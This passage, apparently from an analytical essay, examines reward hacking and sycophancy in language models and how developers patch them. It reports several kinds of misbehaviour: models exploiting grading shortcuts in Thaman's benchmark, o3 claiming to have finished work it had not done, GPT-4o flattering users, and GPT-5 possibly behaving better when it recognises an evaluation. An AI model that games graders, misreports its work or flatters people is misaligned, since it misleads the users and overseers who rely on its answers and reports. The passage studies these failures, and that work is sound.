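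Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly by imitating good answers, exploited the tasks 0.6 percent of the time, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, did so 13.9 percent of the time. Thaman calls this an association because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

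The published sample sizes and confidence intervals fit about 275 scored runs per model, which would mean roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. That difference is far too large to be chance. But the paper lists a rate above zero for V3 in each of the four kinds of task, which would require at least four exploits. The claim that the gap appears in all four therefore deserves less weight.

Higher capability was not associated with more exploitation across the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and no recorded exploits. R1-Zero succeeded 81.2 percent of the time, only slightly more than V3's 77.8 percent. Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 percent, compared with zero for both newer Claude models. Anthropic's models therefore became more capable while exploiting the standard tasks less, as expected under the patchable-defect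 view.

Results on harder versions of the same tasks complicate that conclusion. Thaman kept the shortcuts the same but lengthened the honest work, which raised the median successful honest run from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rates for the two newest Claude models rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance. A shortcut becomes more attractive when the honest route gets longer, so a developer should test a fix on tasks as hard as the ones the next model will face.

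Thaman fixed the environment by hiding files that the models didn't need, protecting the grading code and verifying each step. This cut the models' average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Thaman expects such fixes to bring diminishing returns as models learn to find subtler exploits, but the benchmark has not yet measured that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

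Companies also patch assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. Their records show how patches work in practice, although the judge isn't held fixed, since the model, the reward and the tests all change together. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began sending to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

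In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed the model's memory and its use of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

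A small shift in weights can cause this. Suppose the main signal takes off 1 point for flattery and the users' signal adds 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.2 points overall, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gains 0.2. With the second set of weights, training rewards flattery, even though users like it no more than before and there is no new exploit.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

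The live comparison was a weak check on this fault because, like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on it, as were the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early.

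The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The comparison fits the repair, which took a few days and restored a working version, but it fits the cause less well. In ordinary software, removing the faulty change removes the fault. OpenAI removed the update, but its users still preferred agreeable answers, so training any later model on their feedback would again reward such answers.

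### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI's next fix changed the reward. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company explained that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model less than training does. It therefore scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and trained GPT-5 on that score. On a fixed set of test messages, sycophancy scores (lower is better) were 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the reasoning version. In early measurements on real conversations, the fast version was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users.

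This is a large drop, and it happened in a more capable model. The evidence is weaker, though, because OpenAI had begun training directly against sycophancy. OpenAI did not specify whether the grader that supplied the reward also produced the test scores. If the same grader did both, part of the drop could come from answers that please users in ways the grader misses. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the improvement but worried that pushing a model away from blatant flattery teaches it a subtler kind that people don't notice. He also thought that targeting one bad behavior at a time won't work in the long term.

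OpenAI took a similar approach to deception in GPT-5. Its predecessor, o3, sometimes claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done, and OpenAI noted that models can learn to trick fallible graders when success earns a high reward. The company gave GPT-5 partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The share of deceptive answers fell from 47 to 17 percent on coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, from 61 to 11 percent when browsing tools were broken, and from 87 to 9 percent on questions about missing images. A broad patch can evidently work on a stronger model, although it didn't eliminate deception.

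Such tests may also fail to show how a model behaves outside them. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment evaluation in 14 percent of samples. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better under evaluation than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's models improved over the same period. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online review of company announcements. Both companies evaluated their own models with their own tests.

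After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests moved from sycophancy toward a related problem, emotional reliance, which is an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for it in the autumn of 2025. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behavior it wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) both include the emotional reliance test, but neither lists a separate sycophancy test.

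The August card compares six versions of ChatGPT's models in long simulated conversations with difficult users. These are the shares of the models' messages that broke OpenAI's safety policies:

| Model version | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1% | 3.3% |
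| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5% | 8.9% |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. The June-to-August change in emotional reliance was not statistically significant, and that column may show little more than noise. The rise in self-harm failures between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol was significant, although OpenAI saw no matching increase in live experiments. The new model kept only part of the June improvement.

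Self-harm policy is a different subject from flattery, but the pattern matters for any patch. A fix in ordinary software stays in the code until someone changes it, whereas a fix in a language model is stored in billions of parameters, and developers have to preserve it or train it in again each time they replace the model. An old fault can therefore return without any new exploit, which neither the patchable-defect view nor the adaptive-failure view describes well.

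By the companies' own measures, open flattery decreased between the spring and the end of 2025. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable score for its 2026 default models, so we can't tell from its system cards whether flattery has since returned. Agreeableness seems to have survived in other forms. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions often gave in to a simulated user who kept insisting on wrong answers.

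More capable models may also pay closer attention to their judges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on verbalized metagaming, its term for a model reasoning about how its work will be graded. Days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Users' preferences can also work against a fix. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic and that the old one had been more human and engaging. Surge AI, which supplies human evaluators, called the reaction a swift backlash and investigated it through a blind comparison with 490 paid evaluators. Some of what those users missed was probably ordinary warmth, which is reasonable to want. But a developer who trained on the users' votes would have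 trouble restoring the warmth without also bringing back some of the flattery.

LMArena is a public website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors to choose between the answers of two anonymous ones. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a score that put one of them second on the site. Meta had earned this score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it released a different version to the public. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized for human preference, and LMArena tightened its rules. Meta replied that it routinely experiments with custom variants. The released version ranked around thirtieth when LMArena later listed it.

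The dispute widened that month when Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper argued that a few large companies could test many private variants on LMArena and publish only the best score, and it counted 27 such variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release. LMArena rejected much of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

Tuning a chatbot for votes changes the chatbot, while publishing the best of many variants inflates the score even when the variants are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equal variants will look about 20 points better than it is. Fresh votes on the chosen variant remove this regressional effect, but they don't undo the tuning, because new visitors will like the same things.

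The fall in rank doesn't prove that voters were fooled, since they may have enjoyed the chattier version and judged its conversational quality correctly. But many voters can't check an answer, so their votes reflect their impression of it. Researchers also train on such votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one reward model in their reading experiment.

### Faults that never enter the record

Companies decide which faults to test for and which results to publish, and they revise their tests as models change. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards unless they appear in the same table. A company may drop a test because the fault has nearly disappeared, because a better test has replaced it, or because the results were unwelcome, and the test's absence alone doesn't show which.

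A fix can reduce the errors that raters and users report by more than it reduces errors overall. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's factual errors on three sets of prompts. One set consists of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, so it leaves out every error that users believed. Suppose users notice 30 percent of a model's errors, and a patch removes 60 percent of those and none of the others. Flagged errors fall by 60 percent, but total errors fall by only 18 percent.

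In this case there is evidence that the improvement was real. OpenAI also used a grading model with web access to check answers to ordinary factual questions and to difficult medical, legal and financial ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors on all three sets. This check doesn't depend on what users noticed. When OpenAI compared a similar grader with people for GPT-5, the two agreed on 75 percent of claims, and inspection of the disagreements showed that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed.

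The GPT-4o episode ended quickly because the flattery was so crude that users complained within days. An update that made wrong answers 10 percent more convincing would produce no such complaints, and the thumbs-up rate would probably rise. To detect the change, a company would need specialists with sources and plenty of time to check a random sample of the answers that users approved, and it would have to repeat the check in the same way for every new model.
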